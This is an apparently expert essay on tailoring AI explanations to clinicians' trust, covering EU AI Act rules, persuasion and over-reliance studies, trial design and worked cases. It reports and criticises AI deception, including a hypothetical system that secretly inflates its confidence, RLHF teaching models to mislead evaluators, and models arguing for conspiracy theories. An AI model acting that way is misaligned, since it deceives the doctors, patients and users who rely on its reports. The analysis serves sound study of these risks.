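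According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

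An applicant rejected for a loan could use this right. The hoarse boy's parents probably couldn't, because ordinary diagnostic systems fall under Annex I. The doctor couldn't either, because the decision isn't about the doctor. If a bank clerk had rejected the loan after seeing an adjusted explanation, an honest account of the system's role should arguably mention the adjustment, though the article does not state this.

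It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. A court could interpret this either way. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may add little in practice to the similar one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

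### One lawful and one doubtful adjustment

A system might show a counter-explanation when a doctor's trust is above 8, using doubts from the model's own attempts at the case. The hospital has explained the rule, doctors can turn it off, and a label states the trigger each time. This looks like what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims and workings, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate it. The counter-explanation will sometimes lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a patient may suffer. Article 5 still doesn't apply, because all four of its conditions have to hold and the technique is neither covert nor deceptive. The system also supports the purpose of Article 14.

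The doubtful case is a system that secretly inflates its stated confidence from 80% to 97%, but only for doctors who distrust it. The 97% figure is false and designed to change decisions, so the second condition is probably met. The third probably is too, at least for doctors who would have rejected the advice at 80%. Authorities usually consider the average person in the affected group, but the Commission allows them to look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised, as it is here.

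The remaining condition is harm. Confusing two mild throat infections might never cause enough harm to meet the threshold. But the same software would also exaggerate its confidence when a child has a dangerous swelling of the airway, and a developer could easily foresee that. The harm may fall on "another person", so the deceived doctor need not be the one harmed.

The developer's best defence would be that the false figures prevent more mistakes than they cause. Suppose they lead doctors to accept 50 diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected, of which 30 are correct and 20 are wrong. The Commission weighed benefits against harms for the stop-smoking chatbot, but the people who bore the discomfort in that case also got the benefit, whereas here 20 patients get the wrong diagnosis so that 30 others can get the right one. The guidelines don't settle whether a regulator should offset the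 harm to one group against the benefit to the other. Once Articles 13 and 14 apply, the case against the developer would be simpler, because a false confidence figure prevents the hospital and the doctor from understanding the system's limits.

An adjustment that falls outside Article 5 can still be unlawful. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, already regulate many manipulative practices. A named doctor's trust ratings are personal data, so using them requires a lawful basis, even for the announced counter-explanation. Developers can't rely on the AI Act's research exemption once they test a system under real-world conditions, such as on a hospital ward.

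### What developers' own rules leave open

Companies that make language models publish rules for them, which apply outside the EU too. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, for example by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts, or selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also says Claude should encourage independent thinking. Its test of whether Claude would be comfortable telling people how it was influencing them is close to the disclosure question discussed earlier. Both companies revise these documents, so a designer should check the latest versions.

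Both sets of rules would count against a model that decided on its own to hide the clinic from the doctor. They are less clear when the hospital's software chooses what to show. The model might write two honest paragraphs, one arguing for a diagnosis of laryngitis and one against, and a separate program might then show whichever suited the doctor's trust rating. The model would have no agenda of its own and would have hidden nothing, but the doctor would still see only one side.

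The prompt in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments raises a related problem. Both companies let their models write persuasive text on request, and Anthropic treats such text as a performance that doesn't have to express Claude's own view. A doctor who reads that text under the heading "Why the system chose laryngitis" doesn't know it is a performance, though the developer who asked for a convincing case does.

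Anthropic also forbids businesses that build on Claude from having it manipulate users against their own interests. This rule protects someone using a health app for themselves better than it protects a patient whose doctor uses one. A doctor persuaded into a wrong diagnosis may lose very little, and the rule's wording doesn't make clear how much weight the patient's interests should get, since the patient isn't the user.

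## Testing an adjustment, and why acceptance is the wrong measure

An adjustment can be honest, disclosed and lawful and still lead doctors to make more wrong diagnoses. Finding out requires testing it on people, which researchers rarely do for any kind of explanation. *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, an article in the Croatian magazine Bug, reports that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The reviewers expected 30 to 40% of the papers to support their claims with tests on people, but only 126 (0.7%) did.

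When developers do run tests, the easiest measure is how often users accept the advice, because the software usually records it and developers don't need to know the right answer. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how willingly 1,107 delivery riders accepted fines imposed by an AI system. Acceptance rose when the explanation either gave details of the rider's own delivery or described how the rider could have avoided the fine, but fell when it did both. That is useful to know if the riders deserved the fines, but an explanation that persuaded riders to accept undeserved fines would have scored just as well.

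### Explanations with almost nothing in them

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that showed only how long each route would take. Participants chose once on their own, then again after seeing an AI agent's recommendation. The researchers had designed the agents to mislead. The agents typically recommended a longer route, as if a shopkeeper had paid to have cars sent past the shop, and none gave a real reason for the recommendation.

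| Agent's explanation | How often people changed route | Share who wanted this agent in their car |
|---|---|---|
| Long, general text about topics such as topography and traffic signals | over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery about the user's taste | 18% | 4% |

Masters and colleagues report that 88% of participants changed their minds, meaning that 44 of the 50 did so at least once. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone with a 30% chance of giving in to each recommendation would have an 88% chance of changing at least once in six tries. The rates for each agent are more informative, and 43% is still high for explanations that gave no reason to prefer the route.

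The two most persuasive agents were also the two that people most wanted to keep. A company judging by either acceptance or customer preference would therefore have picked them, even though both were working against the driver. Fact-checking would not have revealed the problem with the long text either, because every statement in it was true.

The researchers also tried an agent that recommended a bad route but displayed the options in a plain table, ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. This agent differed from the others in several ways, so it isn't clear which one mattered. Participants may also have assumed that a navigation program knew about traffic or roadworks that the map didn't show. That would be sensible with a real navigation program, and it may be part of why an empty explanation can work.

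### Explanations for wrong answers

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare the same advice with and without it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The labels were sometimes wrong, and in those cases the explanations supported the wrong answer.

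A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, in the wrong direction. Most of the damage came from the label, but the explanation increased it by over 40%. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first impulse were not significantly better protected. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't logically support the conclusion.

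Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

*When AI Persuades* tested more recent explanations, written by the model Llama 3.3. In it, 205 people saw 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and the explanation supported it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. In about 65% of cases, that reason was the explanation, and trust in those cases averaged almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When people said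 they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie is a little misleading. People who spot a wrong answer often credit their own knowledge, so those who credit the explanation are disproportionately people who missed the error. Across all the answers, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the system was right, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale. In biology, medicine and health, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones, with averages of 5.10 and 4.76. They did much better in mathematics and logic, where wrong answers averaged 3.95 and right ones 4.98.

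The most convincing explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, and flattery was generally less convincing. This makes it less likely that users will recognise manipulation by its style. However, the participants were not doctors, and they rated their trust instead of making decisions. Nobody saw an answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the misplaced trust the explanations caused.

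### Evaluators who agreed with wrong rejections

In 2026, several reports claimed that written AI explanations had led experienced evaluators to reject good proposals. The reports were almost certainly based on the experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), because the number of evaluators and the setting match. In that experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for a health competition run by MIT Solve. "Experienced" overstates the group's expertise, since 156 of them were community screeners and only 72 were experts, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*.

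Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons. Evaluators who saw the recommendations were 19% (apparently percentage points) more likely to agree with them, and the increase was greatest when the AI recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. But evaluators who saw the written reasons did not make better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation, and the reasons may have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

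A later version seems to report worse results for the explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. The reasons also led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. In both versions, adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve decision quality, but the results differ on whether advice with reasons was better than no advice.

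Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* gives second-hand figures showing that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons, compared with 54% for people working alone. If these figures are right, a company that tracked only total agreement would have seen no difference between the two designs, even though one led to many more wrong rejections. However, the panel's verdict was only an opinion about which ideas deserved another look, and some that it would have rejected might have succeeded.

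Counting how often people reject advice is no better a measure. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants read biographies and an AI system predicted whether each biography's subject was a teacher or a professor. When the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" instead of words about the job, participants overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often. They reasonably suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

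### Optimising for approval

Herman's worry about keeping the explanations users rate highest applies equally to keeping those that lead users to accept the most advice. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with users. With one style of explanation, users accept 70% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. That makes 58 acceptances and 30 errors, since users reject right advice 21 times and accept wrong advice 9 times. With a second style, they accept 75% and 60%, which makes 70.5 acceptances and 35.5 errors. A developer who compared only acceptances would choose the second style, even though it leads to more errors.

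Ordinary training can teach a language model to win acceptance for wrong answers. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train it to earn higher ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

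Training aimed at persuasion can also reduce accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. Political arguments differ from diagnoses, but a developer who trained a model to make doctors accept its advice would create a similar incentive.

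### When fewer errors cost more

Even counting errors isn't enough, because some errors do more harm than others. In an invented example, users disagree with the system 100 times, and the system is right in 55 cases and the users in 45. An adjustment cuts under-reliance, the share of right advice that users reject, from 60% to 40%, but raises over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that they accept, from 30% to 45%. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

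| Per 100 disagreements | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 22 | 33 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| **Total acceptances** | 35.5 | 53.25 |
| Right advice rejected | 33 | 22 |
| **Total errors** | 46.5 | 42.25 |
| **Total cost** | 73.5 | 82.75 |

The weighted error total counts each wrongly rejected piece of advice once and each wrongly accepted piece three times. This total rises by about 13% with the adjustment, although the adjustment looks successful when measured by acceptances, which rise by half, or by the number of errors, which falls by about 9%.

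The general formula for the cost of 100 disagreements is

$$\text{cost}=100\,\bigl[s\,U+k\,(1-s)\,O\bigr]$$

where s is the share of disagreements in which the system is right, U is the under-reliance rate, O is the over-reliance rate, and k is how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. The adjustment prevents 11 wrong rejections and causes 6.75 wrong acceptances. It therefore does more harm than good once k is greater than 11/6.75, or about 1.6.

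Many researchers would summarise this result by adding the two rates, as Srinivasan and Thomason do in their "combined error". The sum falls from 90% to 85%, which again looks like an improvement. Adding the rates gives them equal weight, but the formula multiplies under-reliance by 0.55 and over-reliance by 1.35 (three times 0.45). A one-point rise in over-reliance therefore adds about two and a half times as much to the total as a one-point fall in under-reliance removes. With k at 3, equal weights would be correct only if the system were right in 75% of disagreements. Srinivasan and Thomason also report each rate separately, so a hospital could apply its own weights to their results.

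The table also shows that the extra acceptances were no better chosen than the earlier ones. Of the advice users accepted, 62% was right before the adjustment (22 of 35.5) and 62% after it (33 of 53.25). If users had ignored the system in every disagreement, they would have made the most errors (55, all wrong rejections) but at the lowest cost (also 55). A hospital with these costs should ask whether to show the advice at all.

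Signal detection theory gives a way to separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept. Let H be the share of right advice that users accept and F the share of wrong advice. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

Here d′ measures how well users tell right advice from wrong, and c is their threshold for accepting it. In the example, users became only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38) but much more willing to accept advice (c fell from 0.39 to −0.06).

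*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used the same theory in an experiment with 290 people. The experiment compared a design that gives recommendations with one that helps people examine hypotheses, like the evaluative AI described earlier. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before deciding, which changed the mix of errors they made. This affected experts as much as novices.

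The people responsible for the decision have to judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and this ratio can differ between cases. If the system proposes a mild infection and the doctor suspects a dangerous swelling of the airway, wrongly accepting the advice is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. If the system proposes the swelling instead, wrongly rejecting the advice is much worse. The hospital should set these ratios before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the ones that favour its product.

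### Designing the trial

A designer can first check how much an explanation could improve decisions. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating how well an ideal reasoner would do with all the information in each case, then subtracting how well people already do without the explanation. The difference is the most an explanation could add. In their example, which used chest X-rays and other records, the ideal reasoner scored about 25% better by using the information about individual patients. If doctors already achieved nearly all of that gain, even a very good explanation would make little difference.

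The main comparison should be between people randomly assigned to get the adjusted explanation and people assigned to get the standard one. Assigning people is better than assigning individual cases, because an adjustment on one case can change how much a doctor trusts the software on the next. If doctors discuss the software with each other, the hospital may need to assign whole wards.

Two more groups would help explain the result. One would see only the advice, as in Danry's experiment. The other would see an uninformative text as long as the adjustment and wait the same time before deciding. Masters's long-winded agent could be a model for this text, provided participants work on past cases and aren't treating patients. If the uninformative text works as well as the adjustment, the adjustment's content isn't helping. Users should also record a first answer before seeing the advice, to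 show how they would have done without it.

The trial also needs enough cases in which the system is wrong. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a study that guaranteed this by giving students eight AI suggestions for improving a written proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One group of 65 had to justify each decision in writing, another 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and 66 could accept or reject them all together. Because the researchers knew which suggestions were flawed, they could tell good acceptances from bad ones.

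If researchers plant too many errors, people adapt to them. In *When AI Persuades*, where three quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 during the session. The share of errors should therefore be fairly close to the real one. If it isn't, the researchers can measure the two rates separately and use the real value of s in the cost formula, although this won't correct for any change in behaviour. They shouldn't plant errors in the care of real patients, so this part of the trial has to use past or simulated cases.

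A trial with too few errors can make a harmful adjustment look safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 45%, at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about 160 pieces of wrong advice in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times0.70+0.45\times0.55)}{(0.45-0.30)^2}\approx 160$$

These must all be cases where the user initially disagreed with the system. If the system is wrong in 45% of disagreements, and disagreements occur in 43% of cases, each group needs about 830 cases. Trials of more accurate systems must be larger. The study of ear images contained only 49 to 65 such errors in 1,300 readings, so a trial with that system would need at least 3,200 readings per group. The number would be higher in practice, because several decisions by the same doctor provide less information than the same number by different doctors.

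### Different users and later performance

An average can hide harm to one group of users. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. Some saw which facts had counted in the particular case, and others saw a general summary of the model's rules. When the system was wrong and its confidence was low, the case-specific explanation cut copying of the wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people who scored low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of enjoying mental effort. Among high scorers, it raised copying from 17% to about 24%.

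This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 133 decisions and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The paper's statistical model also implies much higher rates of copying in the hiring task, about 81% for low scorers who saw the general summary. The effect sizes are therefore doubtful, but the pattern is plausible enough to test again. In *When AI Persuades*, people aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (a difference of 0.14 points), while the difference was 1.07 points for people aged 65 and over.

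Researchers should choose which groups to compare before the trial. If they test ten groups and there is no real effect in any of them, they have a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result by luck. For a diagnostic system, the obvious groups to include are trainees and specialists, and lay volunteers can't substitute for either. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in Nature Medicine that tested primary care doctors and laypeople. It suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

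Questionnaires and observation can help explain a result but can't replace it. In the nurse scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant improvement in questionnaire scores for trust or user experience, and the only hint that people were checking the rota less came from eye-tracking.

The trial should end with doctors working without the system, because an adjustment may improve today's decisions while leaving doctors less able to make them alone. Carnegie Mellon University's *ai for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes an experiment in which 61% of the AI users said they had asked for direct answers, and this group's rate of solving problems dropped. People who asked only for hints or clarifications did as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more capable or more motivated to begin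 with.

A trial can avoid that problem by assigning the type of help at random, as Buçinca and colleagues did when they tested contrastive explanations. A few weeks later, the hospital should test the doctors on new cases without the system, and compare those who had the adjusted explanation with those who had the standard one. It could include some cases the system would have got wrong, to see whether doctors have learned to make the same mistakes.

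### When to withdraw an adjustment

Before the trial begins, the hospital should decide which results would make it withdraw the adjustment. Otherwise, after months of work and some encouraging acceptance figures, people will find it easy to explain away bad results.

Most importantly, the hospital should withdraw the adjustment if it leads to decisions with worse overall consequences than the standard explanation does, even if acceptances rise and errors fall. It should also set a limit on over-reliance for the most dangerous diagnoses, because better decisions about sore throats shouldn't offset more missed airway emergencies.

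A small trial can miss a large rise in over-reliance. With only 40 pieces of wrong advice in each group, a rise from 30% to 45% would not be statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant increase". The hospital should instead require evidence that any increase is smaller than an agreed limit. Until then, it should use the adjustment only in simulated cases or a closely supervised trial.

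Other results call for a narrower response. If an empty text and a pause work as well as the adjustment, the hospital can remove the text and keep the pause. If the harm falls mainly on a group the researchers chose to examine in advance, such as trainees, the hospital can withdraw the adjustment for that group. If doctors get worse at diagnosing without the system, the hospital has to weigh that against the better decisions they make with it, since doctors may have to work without it when it fails or when they change jobs. If the adjustment stops helping once doctors know the rule behind it, the hospital should drop the adjustment rather than hide the rule.

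An adjustment that succeeds in a trial may later stop helping. In the worked example, if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the adjustment reduces errors only while the system is right in more than 43% of disagreements. If accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the system has to be right in more than 69% of them for the adjustment to help. A software update, or use in a clinic with younger patients, could push the share below these limits even if doctors respond in the same way. The hospital should therefore recalculate the share after each major change and suspend the adjustment if it falls below the limit.

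To keep measuring the effect in normal use, the hospital could continue to give a random tenth of its doctors the standard explanation. It should review the results at times fixed in advance, because someone who checks every week will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. A serious injury that staff can trace to the adjustment is a reason to suspend it immediately.

All of this requires the hospital to learn the correct diagnosis often enough, and soon enough, to act on it. If a sore throat gets better under either treatment, the hospital may never find out which diagnosis was right. It could ask specialists to review a random sample of disagreements without telling them what the system recommended. If it can't do that, it has no way of noticing that an adjustment is causing harm, and it should keep the standard explanation.

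## Four cases decided step by step

A designer can combine the earlier steps into one procedure:

1. Identify the source of the disagreement: a mistake of fact, justified distrust or different values.
2. Estimate who is right, preferably from past disagreements where someone later learned the answer.
3. Choose the mildest adjustment that could help. Leaving the explanation alone is always one of the options.
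4. Ask the four questions about manipulation.
5. Settle who has to consent and what users need to know.
6. Test the adjustment against the standard explanation, weighing each kind of error by the harm it does.

An early answer can end the process. For example, there may be nothing to correct if the user and the system disagree about values. The four cases below have different outcomes, and in each, one fact could reverse the decision.

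### A radiologist who discounts accurate predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate how likely various conditions were. Depending on the round, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI model's probabilities, both or neither. The model used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

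By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

It would be natural to blame distrust and try to make the AI more convincing. But only 16% of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues found two errors in how radiologists combined its prediction with their own judgement, and a more convincing AI would correct only one of them. They modelled a radiologist's final odds as

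$$\log O_{final}=b\,\log R_{AI}+d\,\log O_{own}$$

where O_own is the odds the radiologist gave before seeing the prediction, and R_AI is the factor by which the prediction changes the odds. An ideal reasoner would have b and d equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also calculated R_AI as if the prediction were fresh evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

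An invented example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 40%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, so the radiologist should probably lower theirs a little. But someone who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will compare it with the 10% base rate and think it multiplies the odds by 3.9. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 50%. If a persuasive explanation raised b to 1, it would rise to about 73%.

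The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the information would have been to lower them. Seeing the AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

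So whether the AI or the radiologists are right depends on the prediction. The AI alone did better than radiologists did with its help when it gave a probability below 20%, but radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain.

A mild adjustment would treat these cases differently. Next to a very low prediction, the screen could show how often specialists had agreed with the AI at that level. When the AI is unsure, the screen could hide its prediction unless the radiologist asks for it. A permanent note could explain that the AI uses the same X-ray as the radiologist but not the patient's history. All of this information is accurate, and the case for the AI gets weaker when its advice is weak. Radiologists can be told the rule, and they can use it to learn when the AI is useful. The hospital could introduce it like any other procedure, because it applies to everyone and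 doesn't require trust ratings.

There isn't much basis for tailoring it to individuals anyway. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists' experience and unassisted accuracy did not predict who would benefit from the AI. They also cite Martin (2026), who found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. If that holds up, telling radiologists how accurate they are might help more than explaining the AI.

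The adjustment would still need a trial, because the experiment tested bare probabilities, not explanations. The trial should also include the option of letting the AI decide some cases alone. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculations, the best policy gives most cases either to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist using AI. If that works in practice, radiologists won't need explanations for the clearest cases.

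I would make this adjustment, subject to the trial, unless the hospital's radiologists were right in most of their disagreements with the AI's very low predictions. That could happen if they had learned something from the clinical history that the X-ray didn't show. The published averages don't rule this out, because they cover all the cases with low predictions, not just the disagreements.

### A loan officer who overrides a biased model

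In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk, and participants decided which should get a real $10,000 loan. When the explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that was most profitable for the lender. The participants were not professionals; Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

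An officer who makes one of these overrides may not have made a mistake. Suppose the AI puts the risk of default at 10% for one borrower and 14% for the other, and the whole difference comes from the second borrower's sex. An officer can accept both figures and still refuse to let sex decide who gets the loan. A lender that counted these overrides as errors would see under-reliance, and might have the system respond with more reasons, perhaps about the borrower's savings or missed payments. But more evidence about repayment doesn't answer the officer's objection. American law also forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so the officer may be keeping the lender from breaking the law.

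As in the biopsy example, the disagreement formula doesn't apply to a dispute about values. The lender can argue openly for its lending policy, but the system shouldn't adjust what the officer sees to promote that policy.

In the same experiment, participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the AI's predictions but tended to avoid its explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were framed as purely financial or left out demographic information. A lender could therefore make the problem harder to notice by relabeling the reasons as "financial factors" so that officers read them without discomfort. That would fail the first question about manipulation, because a reasonable officer would conclude that race and sex had played no part.

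If the lender changes anything, it should make the explanation harder to avoid. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, participants whose pay depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay was neutral. Showing the explanation automatically would help, and a bonus that didn't depend only on repayment might too.

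People can also fail to see that an explanation would be useful. In Chan's second experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation worth more, because participants would know to discount the rating if it was based on the gap. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

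Real loan officers may also do better when they can disagree with the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Some of those gains may have come from catching ordinary factual errors, so the result doesn't show that officers can always override the AI on grounds of fairness without reducing accuracy. Officers who have favourites can also make unfair overrides. The lender should ask officers to record their reasons, and check both the overrides and the model for bias.

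I would not change the case made for the recommendation here unless the officer had misread the explanation. To check for this, the lender could rerun the model with the borrower's race and sex changed, and again without data that can stand in for them, such as a postcode. If the risk score stayed the same each time, the dispute would be about a fact after all, and the lender could reasonably show the officer those results.

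### A member of the public who rejects an accurate answer

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

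The journal Science later issued an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%.

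The finding doesn't depend only on that dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most changes made little difference.

The best evidence for adjusting the answer to the person comes from two experiments on breaking news. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes tests on 1,514 Americans after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about seven points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as a fact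 sheet with 15 pieces of information. The conversation also ran for several rounds, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

This is mainly a dispute about facts, and the chatbot is usually right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used another AI system to check the theories that people in similar experiments had named. It classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

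However, the chatbots in these experiments argued against the theories because the researchers had told them to, not because they had weighed the evidence. A company that copied this instruction would have its chatbot argue just as hard against the 2%, so the adjustment would fail the second question about manipulation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested how far that could go. They had the model GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that each participant was unsure about, and measured the average change in belief on a 100-point scale:

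| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate and truthful arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the instruction to be truthful, the model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. In the version without safeguards, users rated the misleading arguments slightly higher than the corrective ones (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5).

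The instruction to be truthful removed most of the misleading effect and reduced the honest version's effect only slightly. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those it often argued against the theory. But the remaining 4.6 points are important. Most of the model's claims were accurate, and it could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A company should therefore tell the model to be accurate about the overall conclusion as well as about each claim.

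It should also test the model it plans to use. When the researchers told newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

A reasonable adjustment is for the chatbot to ask what the person's evidence is, assess the claim before taking a side, and then answer that evidence with sources the person can check. If some of the evidence is good, the chatbot should say so. This approach doesn't seem to depend on secrecy or on a trusted messenger. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the original conversations worked even for people who strongly distrusted AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, such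 conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

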